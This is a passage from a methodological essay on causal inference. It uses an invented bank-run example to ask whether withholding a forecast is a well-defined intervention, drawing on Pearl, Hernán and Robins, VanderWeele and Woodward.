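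The first stage puts limits on ψ. Each person has a probability of receiving the treatment, a probability of the outcome with it, and a probability of the outcome without it. The analyst considers every distribution of these three probabilities that would produce the observed data. To narrow the range, the analyst caps how much the probability of treatment and the overall probability of the outcome may vary between people. L and U are the smallest and largest values of ψ under the remaining distributions. In a large randomised trial everyone has the same chance of treatment, so L and U both equal the observed difference. In the golf example the observed difference is 9 percentage points, L is 5 and U is 43.

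The second stage shifts these limits by a bias term. Knaeble and colleagues call it K, but B avoids confusion with the version:

B = ψ − τ, so L − B ≤ τ ≤ U − B

The analyst chooses B from knowledge of the subject, because the data do not constrain it. For golf, Knaeble and colleagues argue that B could plausibly be 5 points or more, which takes the lower limit for τ to zero or below. In their vaccine example, by contrast, they consider B probably close to zero, because neither participants nor observers knew who had received the vaccine and who had received a placebo. In that trial, 162 of the 21,720 people given the placebo developed Covid-19, against 8 of the 21,728 given the vaccine. If participants had known, the vaccinated might have taken more risks and the others might have washed their hands more often, and B could have been large.

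We know the right values of B in the bank example because we invented the figures. Suppose randomisation has established that ψ is 3.6 points, and imposing publication has the same effect as the supervisor's usual way of publishing. Then B is the chance of a run under the imposed way of withholding minus the 6.4% average.

| Way of withholding that the supervisor would impose | B, in points | τ = 3.6 − B |
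|---|---|---|
| Announced silence | 8 − 6.4 = 1.6 | 2 |
| Old figure left on display | 3 − 6.4 = −3.4 | 7 |
| Silent erasure | 2 − 6.4 = −4.4 | 8 |

The right B depends on which intervention the analyst has in mind. The formula assumes that the outcome has a single chance of happening when somebody imposes "no forecast", but that chance may depend on how the forecast is withheld. An analyst who can't say which way of withholding is meant can still try a range of values for B. Here, values from −4.4 to 1.6 give an effect of publishing between 2 and 8 points, so the effect is positive across the whole range.

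The present version of the method also handles only yes-or-no treatments and outcomes. It assumes that the individuals in the study are independent of one another, which is doubtful for banks, because a run on one can start a run on another.

Other tools for this kind of analysis mostly deal with different assumptions. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (Duarte, 2026) lets an analyst cap the share of the population for which an assumption may fail, and finds the smallest share at which the data no longer determine whether an effect is positive or negative. The framework covers confounding and several other problems, but it assumes SUTVA throughout, which rules out hidden versions of the treatment.

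The mix has a similar threshold. Suppose again that the chance of a run after publication is 5%, and that the supervisor always either announces silence or silently erases the forecast. If p is the share of announced silences, the average chance of a run without publication is 2% + 6p%, which reaches 5% when p is one half. A supervisor who is sure that p is below one half can conclude that publishing raises the risk compared with current practice, even without knowing p exactly.

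## Whether the effect can be defined without naming the means

An average over ways of withholding the forecast depends on the mix of those ways. Pearl holds that a causal effect need not depend on any such mix, because researchers can define the effect of a state without saying how it came about. If that is right for forecasts, "the chance of a run if the forecast is not delivered" may have a single value, and the differences between ways of withholding may be only side effects.

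### A change with no side effects

Pearl writes such a definition with the do-operator. In a structural model, do(X = x) means replacing the equation that normally determines X with X = x and keeping every other equation. Pearl restates Hernán and Taubman's argument as the claim that P(death | do(obesity = x)) has several values for a single x, depending on how people lose weight. He answers that the expression refers to the smallest change that would make obesity equal to x, with diet and exercise left as they were. He pictures "Lady Nature" adding 1% to the fat content of one muscle and letting the rest of the body respond as it always does. No doctor could do this, but the heart would still respond in some definite way. Researchers who want the effect of reaching x by a particular means can define a separate operator for it.

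Under the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, the pressure P of a gas depends on its volume V, its temperature T and the amount of gas n, while R is a constant. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing one of the other three, and those changes have side effects. Yet people talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride without saying how it was changed. Drugs and diets that lower blood pressure also differ in their other effects. By Hernán and Taubman's standard, then, blood pressure has no well-defined effect on any organ, and Pearl asks why doctors bother to measure it.

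The tyre example works because we know that the ride depends on the tyre's pressure and not on how it got to that pressure. We would need similar knowledge about any other variable before treating it the same way.

Pearl also argues that these effects are useful to people who care only about practical measures. A government can ban cigarette advertising but has no direct way to stop people smoking. The effect of smoking on cancer is a biological fact that carries over from one country to another, whereas the effect of advertising on smoking depends on local culture. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, combines the two in a formula. If a measure I affects the outcome Y only through X, and nothing else affects both X and Y, then

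P(Y = 1 | do(I)) = Σ P(X = x | do(I)) × P(Y = 1 | do(X = x))

where the sum runs over all values of x. If smoking had no effect on cancer, the last term would be the same for smokers and non-smokers, and we could conclude without any trial that higher cigarette taxes would not reduce cancer.

### The page, the belief and the run

Pearl does not discuss forecasts, but a small model is enough to apply the do-operator to the bank. Let M be the message, meaning whatever the bank's page on the supervisor's website shows during the month. Let B be the depositors' belief about the bank, simplified to "calm" or "worried", and let Y be 1 if a run occurs. The supervisor chooses M, and then

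B = g(M, U)

Y = h(B, V)

U stands for everything else that affects belief, such as rumours, and V for everything else that affects a run, such as the bank's cash. We assume U and V are independent. Suppose the chance of a run is 1% if depositors are calm and 21% if they are worried. We invented the chances of worry in the table to match the earlier figures.

| Intervention | Chance that depositors are worried | Chance of a run |
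|---|---|---|
| do(M = the forecast) | 45% | 10% |
| do(M = announced silence) | 35% | 8% |
| do(M = old figure) | 10% | 3% |
| do(M = nothing) | 5% | 2% |

If we replace the supervisor's choice with "announced silence" and keep g and h as they are, the result is 0.35 × 21% + 0.65 × 1% = 8%. The same procedure works for the old figure and the empty page. All three interventions are well defined, although we haven't said who changed the page or why. Each is a way of not delivering the forecast, but their results differ.

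The model also supports Pearl's point about usefulness. Worry raises the chance of a run by 20 percentage points, whichever message caused the worry, so the supervisor could predict the effect of an untried notice by asking a sample of depositors how much it worries them. Pearl describes the effect of such a state as a "theoretical limit" on what any measure can achieve through that state. Here, no message that works only through belief can push the chance of a run above 21%. If a new notice raised the chance to 25%, something other than belief must have caused part of the increase.

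We can use the philosopher James Woodward's four conditions for an ideal intervention, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, to judge whether a real act would produce these figures. The table applies them to an act that changes the page.

| Condition | How it could fail at the bank |
|---|---|
| The act alone determines the message | A web editor overrides the supervisor for some banks |
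| The act affects the run only through the message | Staff who see the request telephone the bank |
| The act has no cause that affects the run by another route | The supervisor announces silence because the bank is short of cash |
| The act leaves other causes of the run as they were | The notice coincides with a cut in deposit insurance |

The definition requires that we can work out what would happen if an ideal intervention occurred, even if such an intervention is not feasible.

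Two different acts that produce the same message should then have the same effect. Etievant and Viallon (2019) prove a general version of this in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?* If some causes of X affect the outcome only through X, every intervention on them that produces X = x has the same effect as do(X = x). If the causes also affect the outcome directly, do(X = x) captures only part of their effect, and two interventions that produce the same x can have different effects. Their example is obesity at age 20 and cancer by age 50. Exercise may affect the risk of some cancers directly, so for those cancers a trial of exercise would not measure the effect of obesity.

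This explains why, for the bank, never requesting a forecast and silently erasing it both give a 2% chance of a run. If staff phone the bank after seeing the request, do(M = nothing) still gives 2%, but silently erasing the forecast may not.

### Holding belief fixed

Asking what would happen if the forecast influenced nobody requires a further intervention, do(M = announced silence, B = earlier belief). This answers the objection that an alarming notice is a poor example of withholding because it changes what depositors believe. Suppose an empty page leaves beliefs as they were at the start of the month. Holding belief at that earlier value then gives a 2% chance of a run after either an announced silence or publication, because M has no direct effect on Y and acts only through B. An analyst can calculate this quantity, but it describes a world in which depositors read the notice and are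 unmoved, which the supervisor has no direct way to bring about.

There is a further difficulty with setting belief, because bank runs involve feedback. Depositors who are worried withdraw money, and other depositors who notice become worried too. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, shows that when a system with feedback has settled into equilibrium, do(X = x) can itself be ambiguous. The example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open:

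outflow = inflow

outflow = drain area × √pressure

pressure = gravity × depth

In units where gravity and the drain area are 1, an inflow of 2 gives an outflow of 2, a pressure of 4 and a depth of 4. Suppose someone keeps the depth at 9. If they pour in extra water, the first equation no longer holds, the pressure is 9 and the outflow rises to 3. If they adjust the drain, the second equation no longer holds and the outflow stays at 2. The depth is the same in both cases, so do(depth = 9) does not determine the outflow. Mooij proposes stating which equation the intervention replaces.

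This limits the claim that an effect never depends on how the state came about. In Pearl's models, an intervention on a variable always replaces that variable's own equation. In the bathtub, an intervention on the depth may instead replace the equation that determines the outflow or the one that determines the pressure. Keeping depositors calm could be similarly ambiguous, since hiding other people's withdrawals might work differently from reassuring depositors about their own money. Setting the message avoids this problem as long as the supervisor does not change the page in response to withdrawals, because the message is then outside the feedback loop.

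### A state or a choice among states

The do-operator needs a single value to write into the model, and instructions such as "paint the wall red or blue" or "exercise at least half an hour a day" don't supply one. Logicians call conditions of the form "A or B" disjunctive. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, accepts that such a condition gives a range instead of a single number, with P(y | do(x₂ or x₃)) somewhere between P(y | do(x₂)) and P(y | do(x₃)). Pearl and the epidemiologists therefore agree about partly specified exercise programmes. They disagree about obesity because Pearl regards it as a state, like tyre pressure. We have to decide whether "not delivered" is more like a partly specified exercise programme or a state.

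The best argument for calling non-delivery a state is that scientists routinely treat absence as a condition. Pearl points out, using an encyclopedia article on cholesterol, that they describe the body mostly by what is present or absent, and seldom by how it got that way. A forecast that no reader has received is absent. On this view, an announcement is something extra that the supervisor did, like the operation in liposuction. The smallest change would remove the forecast and add nothing, leaving an empty page and a 2% chance of a run. This is also close to what people usually mean by "if I hadn't told you".

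But the result of the smallest change depends on the website. Suppose the software displays "No forecast this month" whenever the forecast is missing. If we remove the forecast and leave every other mechanism alone, the notice appears and the chance of a run is 8%. If the software instead keeps the last figure on display until a new one replaces it, the chance is 3%. The chance has a single value for each website, so Pearl is right that we need not name a person or a method. But we do have to know what the website shows in place of the forecast, and "not delivered" doesn't specify that.

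The opposing argument is that "not delivered" means do(M ≠ the forecast), and Pearl lists conditions of the form X ≠ x among those that replacing an equation can't handle. An empty page, an old figure and a notice all satisfy the condition, and the chance of a run across them ranges from 2% to 8%. That range assumes a list of permitted messages. A page that told depositors to withdraw at once would also fail to deliver the forecast, and it might raise the chance of a run well above 8%.

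Total cholesterol is a closer comparison than tyre pressure. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, construct an example in which HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it, can each be low or high. Total cholesterol is "medium" when one is high and the other is low. The chance of heart disease is 10% with high HDL and low LDL, 80% with low HDL and high LDL, and about 48% in the population as a whole. A drug that brought total cholesterol to medium could therefore greatly reduce the risk or greatly increase it, depending on which combination it produced. A randomised trial of one such drug would measure that drug's effect without revealing that another might have the opposite effect.

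In a second version of the example, the risk depends only on the total, and is 30% for everyone at the medium level. Total cholesterol then has a definite effect on heart disease, even though people can reach the medium level in two ways. It has no definite effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone. Whether a coarse variable is precise enough therefore depends on the outcome. The same problem arises in studies that send employers invented job applications to detect discrimination. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) points out that changing an applicant's name from Greg to Jamal and changing the university from Harvard to Howard both alter the race an employer is likely to infer, but may affect the chance of an interview differently.

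*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong 2022) uses total cholesterol to distinguish two problems that Hernán and Taubman treat as one. A variable may be so coarse that even ideal interventions on it give different results. Or the variable may be sound but the available interventions "ham-handed", meaning that they also affect the outcome by another route, as exercise does when it strengthens the heart. Dong argues that Hernán and Taubman show only that interventions on obesity are ham-handed. Whether obesity is also too coarse depends on how body fat causes disease, which they do not examine.

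Both problems affect withheld forecasts. The telephone call to the bank is ham-handed, and Pearl can fairly exclude it from the effect of the message. But the difference between an empty page and a notice remains after we exclude every side effect, because depositors respond to the page itself. Even if Lady Nature withheld the forecast, the page would have to either be empty or show something. Without a description of the website, "not delivered" therefore covers both an empty page and a notice, and we can treat it as a single state only for outcomes that are the same whichever page appears.

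One possible reply is that the vagueness disappears once we know what happened. Joseph Halpern and Pearl once left disjunctions out of their account of causes because there are "no truly disjunctive causes once all the relevant facts are known". Günther quotes this remark in *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models* in order to disagree with it. For a past month, the supervisor's records could show which page depositors saw. But an AI system predicting what would happen if the forecast were withheld has no such record, since the supervisor may well publish the forecast that month.

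### Getting a single number from a range

There are several ways to turn the range into a number, and each needs further information. Pearl illustrates this with diners who wish they had asked their taxi driver for either of the town's other two restaurants. Ten percent of drivers take everyone to restaurant 3. The other 90% take eight customers in nine to restaurant 1 and the rest to restaurant 2. Overall, 80% of customers go to restaurant 1 and 10% to each of the others, so a diner who rules out restaurant 1 might expect an even chance of the other two. But if each driver keeps to their habits, 90% of diners would end up at restaurant 2.

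Regional offices of the supervisor could behave like the drivers. Suppose the chance of a run is 8% when an office announces that it is withholding a forecast and 2% when it erases the forecast silently. Suppose also that 10% of offices withhold every forecast and announce it, while the other 90% publish eight forecasts in nine and silently erase the ninth. Half of all withheld forecasts then come with an announcement, so the average chance of a run when a forecast is withheld is 5%. If head office banned publication and each office kept its own way of withholding, only 10% of forecasts would lead to an announcement, and the average would be 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.6%.

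*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) makes a related distinction between two ways to intervene on a treatment that is the total of several components. The intervention may set each component independently of its usual causes, or it may only require the components to add up to the chosen total and let the usual causes determine the split. Head office has the same choice. It could assign each bank's page by lot, or forbid publication and let the offices decide what appears instead.

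Some authors propose general rules for reaching a definite answer. Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, take a weighted average over the different ways of making the condition true. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) uses one particular rule to choose among the detailed interventions behind a coarse one. An AI system could report the resulting number, but a user who doesn't know the weights can't tell what it means. Spirtes and Scheines consider the full range of values the most informative answer when nothing more is known, though they also accept "can't tell". They call it misleading to give one possible value without saying that there are others.

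A stricter rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Rachael Briggs and Kit Fine, accepts a claim about a disjunctive condition only if the claim holds for every way of meeting the condition. Under this rule, "If the forecast were withheld, the chance of a run would be 2%" is false because it doesn't hold for announced silence. "The chance would be below 10%" is true for all the pages in the table. The rule suits a supervisor who needs a guarantee, though it often allows only weak claims.

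The stricter rule also limits consistency, the theorem that Pearl relies on. Suppose the supervisor silently erases a forecast and no run follows, although a notice would have caused one. Under the closest-world account, "if the forecast were withheld, there would be no run" is true, because our own world is the closest one in which the forecast is withheld. Under the stricter rule it is false, because the forecast could also have been withheld with a notice. Consistency therefore holds for "the page is empty" but fails for "the forecast is withheld", if any page without the forecast counts as withholding it.

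### When the variable is what readers see

Much of the dispute disappears if the question is about M, what readers see on the page. Someone who wants a single answer can ask for the chance of a run if the page is empty, or if it carries a notice. The supervisor can choose what the page shows, much as a doctor can choose a pill, so even researchers who restrict causal questions to treatments can accept this one. Without that detail, a question that says only "not delivered" has a range as its answer on Pearl's view, and is too vague to have an answer on Hernán and Taubman's.

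The remaining disagreement is partly about notation. In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, Pearl recommends representing possible side effects in the causal model instead of adding special notation for them. An analyst needs to know about the telephone call with either approach.

A more substantial disagreement concerns belief. Nobody can set depositors' beliefs directly, so a strict reader of Hernán and Taubman would reject "the effect of worry on a run" and ask only about messages. Pearl would keep it, because it allows predictions about notices that nobody has tried. Those predictions could be wrong if "worried" is too coarse a description. Depositors worried by an official notice may withdraw faster than depositors equally worried by a rumour, in which case the figure of 20 points for one message would not hold for another. The supervisor could check whether runs are equally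 common after two messages that cause the same amount of worry.

Dong notes that coarse variables are often easier to measure and cover more cases, so some vagueness may be worth accepting. A record of whether each forecast appeared is simpler to keep than a copy of every page. It would be good enough if the ways of withholding a forecast differed by a tenth of a percentage point, but in the bank example they differ by up to six points.

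To represent a world in which the forecasting programme never existed, the model needs a separate variable for each earlier month's message, and the intervention has to set all of them, because describing this month's page does not cover that world. The chance of a run there was 6% even with nothing to read.

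## Withholdings that cannot be carried out

We can describe a world in which the forecasting programme never existed, and in the bank example the chance of a run in that world is 6%, but no supervisor could bring that world about. People disagree about how much this matters, partly because they treat three questions as one. Does the description of an intervention determine the outcome, or at least its probability? Could any person or institution carry out the intervention? Could anyone check a prediction of what would follow?

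An intervention can pass one of these tests and fail another. Any supervisor could obey the instruction "withhold the forecast", but the instruction doesn't determine the chance of a run, which may be 2% or 8% depending on what the page shows. Silent erasure does determine it, and the supervisor could carry it out. But if the supervisor publishes instead, nobody will observe what erasure would have done to this bank.

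### Whether a cause has to be something people can change

Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, a post on a Harvard blog, traces the motto "no causation without manipulation" to Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, and asks whether researchers keep to it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, is less strict than the motto sounds, and writes that "causes are only those things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments". The words "in principle" allow for experiments that we can conceive of but can't run for practical or ethical reasons. Each unit must potentially be open to either treatment, even if nobody could arrange it.

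Holland compares three explanations of a student's good exam result. If she did well because her teacher coached her, the cause is a treatment, since the teacher could have chosen not to coach her. If someone says she did well because she is a woman, Holland thinks this means only that women tend to do better on the exam, because changing that attribute would make her a different unit. "Because she studied" is harder to classify. We could stop her from studying, but that would be something done to her, like the coaching, while the original claim was about her own choice.

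A forecast passes Holland's test easily, since the supervisor could have either published or withheld it. Dong objects that the test excludes too much, because it rules out attributes such as mass and chemical composition, whose effects scientists have good ways of identifying.

Hernán and Robins replace the motto with a question for anyone who claims a causal effect: "what randomized experiment are you trying to emulate?" The answer, which they call the target trial, should state who is eligible, what the interventions are, how people are assigned to them, which outcomes count, when follow-up starts and ends, and which groups are compared. Nobody has to be able to run the trial. They point out that researchers considered the effects of genetic variants on disease well defined before anyone could alter a gene.

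They do object when researchers imagine an impossible trial without noticing. A study that compares the death rates of obese and non-obese 40-year-olds corresponds to a trial that instantly gives obese people a BMI of 25, which they suggest might be done by "massive liposuction". Almost nobody undergoes such a change, so no records show its effects. They prefer a trial in which people lose 5% of their BMI each year while it is above 25. Someone who starts at 35 would need about seven years. This trial still doesn't specify how people lose the weight, but it no longer requires an impossible change.

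A review by Moreno-Betancur and two co-authors (2024) describes the underlying trade-off. Researchers can define the effect they want by an ideal trial with a representative sample and perfect adherence, but when they choose a trial to imitate, they have to balance how relevant it is to real decisions against how feasible it is to estimate its result.

### A gene, a town and the Moon

Critics suspected that "well-defined intervention" was being used to mean one that people could carry out. VanderWeele, Hernán and two colleagues denied this in a published letter. In *Authors' Reply*, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) welcomed the clarification but said that "intervention" still had no clear definition. They added that "one hour of physical exercise a day" seemed no better specified than a change from a BMI of 35 to one of 25, since different kinds of exercise affect the body differently.

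In *eAppendix for “On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework”*, VanderWeele defines a hypothetical intervention as just the specification of a state, which may be contrary to fact. The intervention is well defined if that state, together with the rest of the universe and the laws of nature, gives each individual a single outcome or a single probability distribution over outcomes. Nobody has to be able to produce the state. VanderWeele thinks whether anyone could matters mostly for how useful the answer is for policy.

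VanderWeele points out that we can easily imagine a person having a different version of one gene and everything else being the same. Imagining a particular town at 30 degrees instead of 40 is much harder, because the wind, the air pressure and the temperature of neighbouring towns might all have to differ too. The town could be at 30 degrees in many different states of the world, and those states could have very different consequences.

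Human actions are often easier to imagine changing in isolation, which may be why researchers prefer them. But the gene example shows that an intervention can be well defined without being a human action. Human actions can also be ambiguous. Taking a pill, for example, could mean taking it in the morning or in the evening, and the difference may matter for some patients.

In the philosopher James Woodward's example of the Moon, the intervention may even be physically impossible. We say that the Moon's gravity causes the tides, so we should be able to say what the tides would be like if the Moon were farther away. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, any real process that moved the Moon, such as the approach of another massive body, might also pull on the oceans directly, so there may be no way to change only the Moon's distance. Woodward argues that the question still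 has an answer, because we can calculate it from Newton's theory. The tidal force falls with the cube of the distance, so at twice the distance it would be an eighth as strong.

The Moon case shows that an intervention can be impossible and still have a definite, well-supported result. But the support comes from a theory that people have tested on many other bodies. Dong points out that researchers outside the physical sciences rarely have such theories and usually know only something about the mechanisms, often just enough to say which way an effect goes. Nobody has a theory of depositors that compares with Newton's theory of gravity. A supervisor can therefore accept that withholding a forecast would have a definite outcome, even when withholding it is impossible, and still have little idea what that outcome would be.

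### Sorting the ways of withholding

None of these authors discusses withheld forecasts. Applied to the bank example, their arguments suggest the following answers.

| Way of withholding | Does it fix the chance of a run? | Could anyone carry it out? | Could anyone check a prediction about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent erasure | Yes | Yes | Yes, over many banks |
| Announced silence | Yes, given the wording | Yes | Yes, over many banks |
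| Recalling a forecast that people have read | Yes, if we say how the supervisor would have withheld it | Only before publication | Indirectly, from similar banks |
| Silencing every forecaster | Yes, given a list of forecasters and what each shows instead | No single operator could | Rarely, unless forecasters coordinate |
| Readers understand the forecast but are unmoved | Only within a model that holds everything else fixed | No | Not directly |
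| Programme never existed | Only with a stated history | Not once it exists | Roughly, from places without one |

Even in the first two rows, checking requires data from many banks. If the supervisor silently erases a forecast and no run follows, that outcome is consistent with both a 2% and a 20% chance of a run. The effect of publication is even harder to check, because only one of the two potential outcomes can be observed for each bank.

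Holland describes two ways round this. The first is to assume that a unit responds in the same way each time, as people do when they flick a light switch off and on and conclude that it controls the light. That conclusion would be unsafe if the light had been flickering by itself, and the assumption is similarly unsafe for banks, because their condition changes from month to month. The second is to compare averages across many units, as in a randomised trial.

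### A forecast that people have already read

Before publication, the supervisor can either publish a forecast or erase it. Once depositors have read it, erasure is no longer possible. The supervisor can take the forecast off the website after ten days, but that is a new treatment, "published for ten days and then removed", and depositors may wonder why it disappeared.

The change doesn't affect the meaning of Y(withheld), which is still the outcome the bank would have had if the supervisor had erased the forecast. Knowing that outcome can no longer help the supervisor decide what to do about this forecast, but it can still matter for assigning responsibility. Nobody could unsend Senator Schumer's letter about IndyMac, but the dispute over its effect concerned a definite event that might not have happened.

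Such an inquiry can use a quantity that Hernán and Robins call the excess fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred without the treatment. For banks whose forecasts the supervisor published, it is

(Pr[Y(delivered) = 1] − Pr[Y(withheld) = 1]) / Pr[Y(delivered) = 1]

Compared with silent erasure, this is (10 − 2)/10, so publication accounts for 80% of the runs that followed it. Compared with announced silence, publication accounts for 20%. An investigator therefore has to say which alternative the supervisor should have chosen, even though neither is still available. Both figures are minimums if publication prevents some runs while causing others. If it prevented every run that silent erasure would have allowed, all the runs that followed publication would be new, and the true share would be 100%.

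Timing matters similarly when the supervisor asks an AI system how likely a run is without the forecast. If the supervisor asks before deciding whether to publish, the answer can inform that decision. If the supervisor asks a week after publication, the forecast can no longer be withheld, and the system would have to ignore anything the forecast has caused since.

### Silence from every forecaster

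Suppose two private firms publish much the same forecast for the bank as the supervisor does, and depositors react the same way whether they read one forecast or all three. If the supervisor withholds its forecast, depositors still react to the other two, as with the second oracle discussed earlier, and the chance of a run stays at 10%.

The probability of a run if nobody forecasts one has a definite value here, 2%, but no single operator can bring that situation about, and it would rarely happen by accident. If each of the three operators independently withholds a random 1% of its forecasts, all three will withhold the forecast for the same bank in one case in a million. With 1,000 banks to forecast each month, that would happen about once every 83 years on average. If the operators agreed to use the same random draw, it would happen for ten banks a month. Even then, a depositor could get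 a forecast by asking a chatbot at home, and the operators would probably never know.

The 2% is useful to someone who could silence all three, such as a legislature considering a ban. A complete ban on such forecasts could lower this bank's risk by up to 8 points compared with publication, provided depositors don't take the ban itself as a bad sign. But the 2% would mislead the supervisor acting alone, who might expect to prevent runs by erasing a forecast and would achieve nothing. An AI system that answers "2%" to a question about withholding "the forecast" should therefore say whose forecasts it assumed were absent.

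A small experiment might provide the missing check. Peter Menzies and Huw Price, two philosophers who tie causation closely to human action, faced a similar problem with earthquakes. Nobody can move continental plates, but they argued that seismologists' artificial simulations of plate movements resemble the real thing closely enough to support claims about what causes an earthquake. Researchers running the simulated bank described earlier could likewise silence every forecaster in the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that small models may leave out processes that matter at full size, so we already need causal knowledge to judge whether a model resembles the real case. An experiment with ten players and a few dollars each could show that a second forecast cancels the effect of withholding the first, but it would be rash to take the 2% figure from it.

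Evidence from models needs similar caution when no experiment is possible. In slides on simulating hypothetical interventions, Moreno-Betancur (2020) ranks simulation results below evidence about well-defined interventions because the simulations need more assumptions.

### Readers who understand the forecast and are unmoved

A designer might try to separate the forecast's content from its influence by asking what would happen if people read and understood the forecast but behaved as if they had not. This resembles VanderWeele's example of a town's temperature, because something else would have to be different for depositors to stay calm after reading that their bank has a 10% chance of a run.

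Perhaps the government guarantees every deposit, and the chance of a run might be close to zero. Perhaps depositors distrust the supervisor, so official forecasts would not steady them when rumours spread, and the chance might be 6%, as in the world without a programme. Perhaps they already knew that the bank was this weak, and the chance was 10% before the forecast appeared. Preventing withdrawals by law would not answer the question either, because depositors who cannot act on a forecast are different from depositors who are unmoved by it. Holland gives the same reason in the case of the student.

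Pearl could reply that we don't need any of these stories, because the structural model in the earlier section breaks the link between the message and belief, keeps everything else the same, and gives 2%. Pearl has also argued that whether a set of bodily factors has a well-defined effect doesn't depend on how easily we can measure them. By analogy, the supervisor's inability to control beliefs wouldn't make their effect undefined.

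The calculation is correct, but a value in an equation doesn't always describe a coherent situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a variable that records whether an animal is a lizard, a kitten or a raven. We can write an equation that links this variable to the animal's colour, but we have no idea what it would mean to turn a particular raven into a kitten. Unmoved readers are less strange, since people often read warnings and ignore them. But someone who understands a forecast and trusts its source will normally come to believe it, so the model has to remove a large part of what reading a forecast involves.

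Idealising may also replace what we wanted to study with something else. Dong discusses an argument that race can be a cause because we can imagine a society whose two racial groups are alike in every other respect that affects wages. Dong replies that race in such a society might no longer be what interests us in our own. Similarly, depositors who never react to official warnings are not the depositors the supervisor has to deal with.

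In the structural model, the result is 2% whether readers are unmoved by the forecast or the page is empty, so the supervisor can replace the idealised question about unmoved readers with one about an empty page, and can test the answer. If the model's assumptions fail, for example because the bank's managers also read the forecast and raise cash, the two questions have different answers, and nobody can check the answer about unmoved readers.

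### If the programme had never existed

A world without the programme is more like the town's temperature than the gene. The staff who run it would have had other work, perhaps inspecting banks, which might have prevented some of the trouble. Private firms might have sold forecasts in its place. The chips that run the system would have been used for something else, which would hardly matter for a bank run but could matter if the forecast were about electricity prices near their data centre.

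In the most extreme case, the question is about the whole world being in a different state. Pearl has remarked that causality disappears if we include the whole universe in a model, because nothing is left outside it to intervene. Some philosophers disagree, since we can imagine the universe in another state and use the laws of physics to work out what would follow. The disagreement matters little in practice for banks, because nobody can derive depositors' behaviour from the laws of physics.

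A better approach is to name the point at which history would have gone differently. Suppose the supervisor's board approved the programme five years ago by one vote. We can then ask what would have happened if one member had voted the other way, a human action that we can easily imagine changing alone. This also settles some of what else would differ, since the staff and money would have gone wherever the board would have sent them. The question then has a much more definite answer, though five years of consequences make it very hard to estimate. Countries that never started such a programme offer a rough comparison, but they may differ in other ways that affect bank runs.

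Knowing the effect of never having had the programme is useful to a country that has not yet started one. Its supervisor could begin with randomly chosen banks to find out what difference the forecasts make. A supervisor who already runs the programme can instead close it. Treating closure as if the programme had never existed is like the instant weight loss that Hernán and Robins criticise, because depositors who have come to expect help from official forecasts when rumours spread would notice that the forecasts had stopped. If depositors took the closure as badly as an announced silence, the chance of a run would at first be about 8%, and a supervisor who relied on the 6% figure would underestimate it by 2 percentage points.

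## How exact the specification must be

Naming a board member whose vote might have gone the other way makes a world without the forecasting programme easier to picture, but it doesn't settle whether the board would have voted again a year later or what the private forecasting firms would have done. Any description of something that didn't happen leaves details open. As VanderWeele notes, researchers who use potential outcomes often acknowledge this, and they make a question more precise by describing the imagined situation in more detail. They disagree with their critics about when to stop adding detail and how anyone would know.

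### Which details count

Hernán's rule is to refine a question until "no meaningful vagueness remains". A question can always be refined further, so the rule needs a criterion for which vagueness is meaningful. *On Well-defined Hypothetical Interventions in the Potential Outcomes Framework* (VanderWeele, 2018) provides one in the definition mentioned earlier, which requires that the state an intervention sets, together with the rest of the universe and the laws of nature, fix the outcome or its probabilities for each individual.

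This doesn't require a complete description. Many states of the universe fit the words "the page is empty", including some in which a clerk cleared the page at nine o'clock and others in which the clerk did so at ten. If they all give the same chance of a run, the words are precise enough. Let s and s′ be two states of the world that fit the description, and let pᵢ(s) be the chance of the outcome for individual i in state s. The intervention is well defined if

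pᵢ(s) = pᵢ(s′) for every individual i and every such pair s and s′

This resembles treatment-variation irrelevance, but it covers every detail the description leaves open, not only how the treatment came about. A detail is meaningful if changing it would change pᵢ for somebody.

Because the condition must hold for every individual, one exception breaks it. Suppose the government guarantees all deposits at 990 of 1,000 banks, so that a notice in place of a forecast makes no difference there. At the other ten, a notice raises the chance of a run from 2% to 8%. "The forecast is withheld" is then ill defined for the 1,000 banks, although the average chance of a run varies by only 0.06 percentage points. Someone who needs only the average could ignore the difference. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, explain that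 researchers can relax consistency in a similar way, by requiring it only for the average outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics.

Requiring exactly equal probabilities is also too strict. If a larger typeface raised the chance of a bank run by one in a million, an ordinary description of a web page would fail because it doesn't specify the type size. VanderWeele treats how well defined an intervention is as a matter of degree, and expects the ambiguity that investigators tolerate to depend on the context and the outcome. Knaeble and colleagues similarly ask how large the bias from hidden versions could be. For forecasts, a simple measure of ambiguity is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that a description allows. If "withheld" could mean either silent erasure or announced silence, the gap in the bank example is 6 percentage points. If the supervisor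 specifies a notice but not its wording, and the possible wordings give probabilities between 7.5% and 8.5%, the gap is 1 point.

### One bank, three outcomes

An intervention can be well defined for one outcome and ambiguous for another. VanderWeele adds that a coarser outcome may reduce the ambiguity, and gives the example of recording whether a patient's systolic blood pressure is above or below 130 instead of its exact value. Suppose a pill would bring the pressure to 124 if taken in the morning and 127 if taken in the evening. "Takes the pill" then determines that the pressure is below 130, but not its exact value. Coarsening doesn't always help, because rounding to the nearest ten would turn the same two readings into 120 and 130.

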